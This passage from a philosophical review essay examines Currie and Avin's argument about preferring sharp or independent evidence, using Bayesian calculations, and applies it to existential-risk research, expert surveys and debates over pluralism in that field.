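Currie and Avin also conclude that the epistemic situation, including the community's standards of good evidence, belongs to the context of justification as well as the context of discovery. Philosophers have often separated discovery (how scientists come up with theories and gather evidence) from justification (whether the evidence supports the theory), and treated only justification as their subject.

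Currie and Avin give two reasons why Bayesian formalism is not enough. First, they say, it can define sharpness and independence, but scientists cannot use it to decide which to pursue in a given situation, or to explain why palaeontologists are right to work differently from chemists. Second, they say, it cannot explain the standards that shape what a community does.

The complaint about situations understates what Bayesians can do, because their theory covers choosing experiments as well as interpreting results. Before running an experiment, they can calculate how much it should reduce uncertainty on average and weigh that against its cost. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of one half, so that settling it completely would yield one bit of information. A laboratory test that is right 95% of the time yields 0.71 bits on average. For the same money, scientists could run three cruder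 tests that are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the three tests together yield 0.59 bits on average, so the scientists should act as obligates and run the laboratory test.

Outside the laboratory, the sharp test is right only 85% of the time and yields 0.39 bits. The three crude tests are now the better choice, so the scientists should act as omnivores. But if the crude tests share a flaw and always agree, all three together yield only 0.28 bits, and the sharp test is again the better choice. The figures are invented, but the calculation links the choice of strategy to the evidential context, which Currie and Avin say a Bayesian cannot do. Kuorikoski and Marchionni mention a Bayesian framework that political scientists already have for combining statistics with case studies.

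Currie and Avin partly anticipate this. They say that making the link would require describing scientists' working conditions and aims. The calculation does need those facts, since someone must supply the costs, the error rates and the degree of overlap. But needing facts as inputs does not make a formal theory inadequate.

The complaint about community standards conflates two claims. The weaker claim is that standards help explain which evidence exists, and that a theory of confirmation leaves this out. This is plausible, and the simulation illustrates it well. The stronger claim is that standards are part of what justifies a conclusion. Borg and colleagues similarly distinguish judging which line of research to pursue from judging whether a belief is justified, and they criticise some earlier models for failing to separate the two. Being an obligate or an omnivore is a way of deciding what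 to pursue, and the simulation cannot show that anything is justified because nothing in it is true or false.

Readers sometimes need to know a community's standards to judge the evidence properly, but the community's approval of those standards adds nothing to the support. Suppose ten teams independently use a method with a likelihood ratio of 8 (a positive result has probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false), and journals publish only positive results. A reader learns only that at least one positive result has appeared. That was almost certain if the hypothesis is true, but it had a probability of 0.65 even if the hypothesis is false, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.5. The reader needs to know the journals' standard to work this out, but a Bayesian can include it like any other fact about how the evidence reached the reader.

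The stronger claim, that a community's preference for a kind of evidence helps to justify its conclusions, is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Ross argues against the philosophers Helen Longino and Hasok Chang that if each community judges success by its own criteria, nobody can say that a community has gone wrong. The same objection applies here, because the community's preference would also partly justify a method mismatch. To call the mismatch a mistake, Currie and Avin need a standard of good evidence that does not depend on what the community prefers.

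## What does the argument mean for research on catastrophic risk, and who has used it?

Currie and Avin discuss policy in one short passage near the end of their paper. They say their model can't be used to determine when a bias is harmful, because that depends on what people want the evidence for. They worry about bias that reduces the supply of the evidence needed for a decision. They expect it to do most damage where results guide policy on large, complex systems, because technology is plausibly outpacing our understanding of its effects. Their examples are the effects of climate change, the effectiveness of medical treatments and the safety of new AI technologies. They write that preferring one kind of evidence in these areas when another is more appropriate "could be disastrous".

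The invented figures used earlier show how such a disaster could happen, though Currie and Avin describe no actual case. Four dull but independent results raised the probability of a hypothesis from 0.01 to about 0.98. Suppose the hypothesis is that a new chemical will damage crops worldwide, and that journals print only single, sharp experiments. The journals would print none of the four results, and a government that relied on them would go on treating the danger as remote. Officials could also make the opposite mistake and respond to a false alarm, by acting on a collection of weak signs when a good experiment is available. Currie and Avin's warning covers both mistakes, although they illustrate only the demand for too much sharpness.

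### Hot and cold searches

Currie discusses catastrophe at length in a companion paper, *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*. Currie argues there that the study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) needs creative science and that scientific institutions reward the opposite. The argument is informal and uses no simulation.

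A scientist is "creative", in the narrow sense used here, to the extent that they are likely to try solutions far from what they already expect to work. Currie calls this a hot search, by analogy with a hot molecule that moves in erratic bounds, while a cold search works methodically through nearby solutions. Asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, most people answer 9 because they expect the odd numbers. But the next number could also be 11, if the sequence is the odd primes with 1 added at the front, or 2, if it is the decimal digits of 359/2645. A hot searcher is more likely to consider such answers.

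A scientific community can be creative even if its members are not. Cautious scientists who start from widely different assumptions will explore many possibilities between them, while bold scientists whose results get lost may add little. A field can also become more creative when a long-held assumption is no longer certain. For over a century, palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into "bird-hipped" and "lizard-hipped" groups. In 2017, Baron and colleagues produced a family tree that divided them differently, and a critical reply failed to restore the old division. Researchers could then pursue hypotheses about early dinosaurs that the traditional division had ruled out.

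Currie's account of why science is cautious builds on the work of the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who blames three historical changes. Science became a profession, so scientists came to depend on their peers' approval. After the Second World War, funding came to depend on peer-reviewed proposals with goals stated in advance. Large laboratories then made many junior careers depend on one leader's choices, which discourages the leader from taking risks. Currie adds a fourth cause, the shortage of jobs. According to a 2017 *Nature* editorial, about three quarters of more than 5,000 early-career scientists surveyed intended to stay in science, but only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post. Scientists who show interest in a disreputable idea may also damage their reputations.

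These are plausible reasons to expect caution, but they do not measure it. Currie admits that there will be exceptions, and does not object to cold searches where they suit the problem. Currie also concedes that the definition of creativity does not distinguish a creative search from a chaotic one. A funder who rewarded distance alone would therefore pay for many bad ideas.

### Why existential risk is hard to study

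Currie identifies four features that make existential risk hard to study. One is that the events are unprecedented, so there is little data to build models from. Asteroids and volcanoes have left a geological record, but new technologies have no such history.

The systems involved are also "wild", meaning that their parts strongly affect one another and outside shocks keep disturbing them. An extreme solar flare, for example, would knock out satellites and temporarily remove the ozone layer. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how trade, transport, health services and politics would respond, and how each response would affect the others.

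Researchers also face unknown unknowns. They are unsure how likely the known dangers are and do not know what other dangers exist. Finally, the subject attracts public attention, and people may overreact to an early warning or stop listening after several warnings come to nothing. Currie cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's argument that people tend to neglect very rare catastrophes because such events are hard to imagine and very large numbers of victims numb concern.

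Not every existential risk has all four features, and other fields share some of them. Currie compares existential risk research to conservation biology, where scientists must often give advice before they are comfortable with the evidence, and to palaeontology, where researchers who use many methods also work with incomplete evidence. Currie concludes from these comparisons that existential risk research should draw on many disciplines, use many methods and take opportunities as they arise.

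Currie calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives promote the results people want, given the epistemic situation. The philosopher Philip Kitcher had already asked which research a society should choose when weighing the value of research against its cost. Currie points out that the cost and efficiency of research depend partly on scientists' rewards, which institutions can change.

The companion paper leaves the design of such changes to later work but mentions some early steps, including US National Science Foundation grants for exploratory research and the journal *PLOS ONE*'s policy of publishing any result judged methodologically sound. In the simulation's terms, *PLOS ONE* lowers the threshold for everybody, while a grant reserved for exploratory work helps only those who do it. Such a grant is closer to Currie and Avin's advice to help the little guy.

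### How a hot search differs from omnivory

The companion paper cites Currie and Avin once, in its discussion of creativity. After describing a search through possible solutions, Currie remarks that one could equally think of a search through sources of evidence. Currie does not use the simulation's results in the argument.

Scientists can do one kind of search without the other. A search is hotter the further scientists depart from their own expectations, and more omnivorous the less background theory their sources of evidence share. Researchers who use boreholes and pollen to check a conventional account of past climate are omnivores, but their search is cold if both methods are routine. Someone who tests a series of outlandish hypotheses on the same computer model is doing a hot search without being an omnivore.

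Currie moves rather quickly from the omnivory of palaeontologists to the creativity of their field. The simulation makes the step look natural because its omnivores explore far more often than its obligates, but that difference comes from how the program was written. In research on existential risk, creativity and omnivory help in different ways. A hot search may turn up a danger that nobody had considered, and independent evidence then helps to establish how serious it is.

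### Does the simulation fit this field?

In footnote 21, Currie and Avin list what a straightforward reading of their model requires. The community must agree on which hypotheses are under consideration. Once somebody discovers a method, the field's gatekeepers must accept its results as evidence. Obligates must agree among themselves about how sharp each piece of evidence is, and omnivores about how independent their sources are. Currie and Avin compare this to what Thomas Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers share a framework and work on problems within it.

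According to Currie, research on existential risk does not meet the first condition, because researchers do not know all the possible sources of danger. Using the metaphor of a landscape, Currie says they do not know its dimensions or where its hills are. They also have no agreed definition of existential risk, which Currie regards as an advantage because different definitions suit different purposes.

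A review of the field's methods suggests that researchers often don't agree on rules of evidence, though Currie does not say whether they do. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) examined 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Two of the analyses it discusses estimated the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape control, yet their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. The researchers had the same hypothesis and method but disagreed about what the historical data showed.

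The simulated scientists also have the advantage of seeing how sharp each nearby method is, which researchers on existential risk usually cannot find out. Beard and colleagues note that nobody can check an expert's record at predicting human extinction, and that skill at short-range forecasts may not carry over to longer-range ones. Even the best forecasters in one large project did significantly worse on questions more than twelve months ahead.

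Currie and Avin's model, in which scientists choose between sharp and independent evidence, fits narrower questions better. Astronomers asking whether an asteroid of a given size will hit the Earth this century have a definite hypothesis and broadly agree about what counts as evidence for it. The model fits much less well when researchers are deciding which dangers to study at all, the question on which Currie most wants creativity.

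### Are the available methods independent?

Beard and colleagues rated ten types of method for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness to policymakers, and found no best method. Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others), adapted scientific models and structured consultation of experts did best overall, but all three are hard for small teams to use. Simple extrapolation from past events is easy to use but scored low on the other three criteria. They conclude that researchers should choose a method to suit their purpose and resources, which is method pluralism in Currie and Avin's sense.

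Their review also provides some of the evidence about real mismatches that Currie and Avin lacked. It found that researchers in the field still repeat poorly made estimates when better ones exist. Easy methods are popular because they are easy, and Beard and colleagues think researchers hide uncertainty because admitting it makes them look less credible. These causes matter more than a taste for laboratory-style sharpness. Of the 66 sources, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source on AI. The greater danger here may be that people mistake dull evidence for sharp evidence.

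Using several methods would help if their errors were independent, but methods with different names can share the same errors. For example, one mistaken belief can distort an individual expert's estimate, a survey of experts and a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a disaster) if the same few people give the estimate, answer the survey and supply the tree's probabilities. Methods that use the historical record also share a weakness, because nobody would be here to record a catastrophe that had wiped out humanity.

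The same problem arises within a survey. Beard and colleagues point out that experts often answer at conferences, and that even anonymous answers from a close-knit community may not be independent. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, twenty experts are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent ones, and adding more experts cannot raise that number above two.

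Expanding the panel from two experts to twenty raises that figure only from 1.3 to 1.9. Adding one equally accurate analyst whose errors are unrelated to the panel's would raise it to 2.9. This is a strong reason for a field that relies heavily on opinion to value independence, and it does not depend on Currie and Avin's simulation. It also means that a new method should count as adding variety only if its experts, data or assumptions are new as well.

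Beard and colleagues apply this idea unevenly. They reject a proposal to show one panel the results of every method before asking for its overall judgement, because this would blend different perspectives and could introduce bias. Yet they recommend wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts see a summary of one another's answers and reasons and may then revise their own. The recommendation is reasonable because discussion can correct errors and spread information, but the revised answers are no longer independent. Keeping each expert's first answer alongside the last would show readers how much of the agreement came from the discussion.

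### Who has used the paper?

Research on existential risk appears to have made little direct use of Currie and Avin's paper. The clearest case is Currie's own citation of it as forthcoming. Beard and colleagues cite Currie's book on the historical sciences, and they cite the companion paper for the view that the subject needs new and creative methods, but they do not cite the paper with Avin. This assessment is based on three reference lists, which are too few to show how widely the paper has been used. Other works, including recent ones, may cite it.

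Researchers in the field have made more use of the companion paper. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, their introduction to a special issue of *Futures*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite it on the scarcity of data and the need for a systematic but creative approach. They want a "thriving ecosystem" of research that covers sudden disasters as well as slow or cascading ones, and that borrows methods such as Delphi and horizon scanning from other fields. The companion paper also reappeared as a chapter, Currie (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

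Other writers have argued for pluralism without relying on the paper. The best known are probably Cremer and Kemp, whose *Democratising Risk* (2021) criticises what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk. They say this approach combines the hope of a technologically enhanced humanity with the views that morality requires maximising total well-being and that the far future matters most. They consider these values unrepresentative of humanity and think it risky to build a field on them.

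Cremer and Kemp therefore want pluralism of values and people as well as of methods. They would bring in researchers with different backgrounds and beliefs, and put policy recommendations before assemblies of ordinary citizens. Their case that diverse groups judge better relies partly on a computational model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which groups of varied problem-solvers outperform groups of individually better ones. The model concerns differences in how people think, and a diverse panel could still rely on a single source of evidence. None of the 190 notes in Cremer and Kemp's 2024 version cites Currie.

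Although both positions can be called pluralism, Cremer and Kemp also disagree with Currie about how much speculation the field should allow. Currie admires the speculative habits of historical scientists and wants a wider search for possible dangers. Cremer and Kemp accept that some speculation is unavoidable but want frameworks that minimize it, and they suggest a plausibility test to stop improbable or fictional events from taking up the field's attention. They also want precise definitions so that others can repeat an assessment, whereas Currie accepts several definitions as long as each discussion makes clear which one it uses.

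The Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies (2023) is also part of this wider campaign for a more varied field, rather than the debate about sharp and independent evidence. The Alignment Forum essay on research eggs and paradigm baskets is closer to Currie's concerns, because it applies his idea of omnivory to the question of when a field should pursue several research paradigms at once. But it takes the idea from his book *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, so it is evidence of the book's influence rather than the simulation's.

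### The risks that are hardest to analyse

The researcher Ben Garfinkel has raised the opposite worry, that the risks that most concern the field tend to be the hardest to analyse. The review by Beard and colleagues fits this pattern, since every source on AI relied on opinion and many researchers in the field consider AI the greatest threat. Cremer and Kemp similarly complain that the field often ranks AI above climate change, about which far more data exist.

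Selection alone could produce such a pattern. Suppose researchers start with ten possible dangers and give each a 10% chance of being a real threat. They can analyse five completely and can learn nothing about the other five. On average, analysis will rule out 4.5 of the first five, while the other five stay at 10%. Most of the dangers left on the list will then be ones nobody can analyse, although these were no more likely to be real at the start.

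The remaining worries may still be justified, since 10% is still the right estimate in the example for each danger that nobody could analyse. But the example does count against relying on creativity alone. A hot search adds suspected dangers to the list, and dull evidence rarely removes any, so a field that was good at imagining dangers and poor at testing them would accumulate worries whether or not the world had become more dangerous. Currie's well-adapted science would therefore also have to reward researchers for showing that a suspected danger is not real, which may take the kind of sharp evidence that obligates look for.
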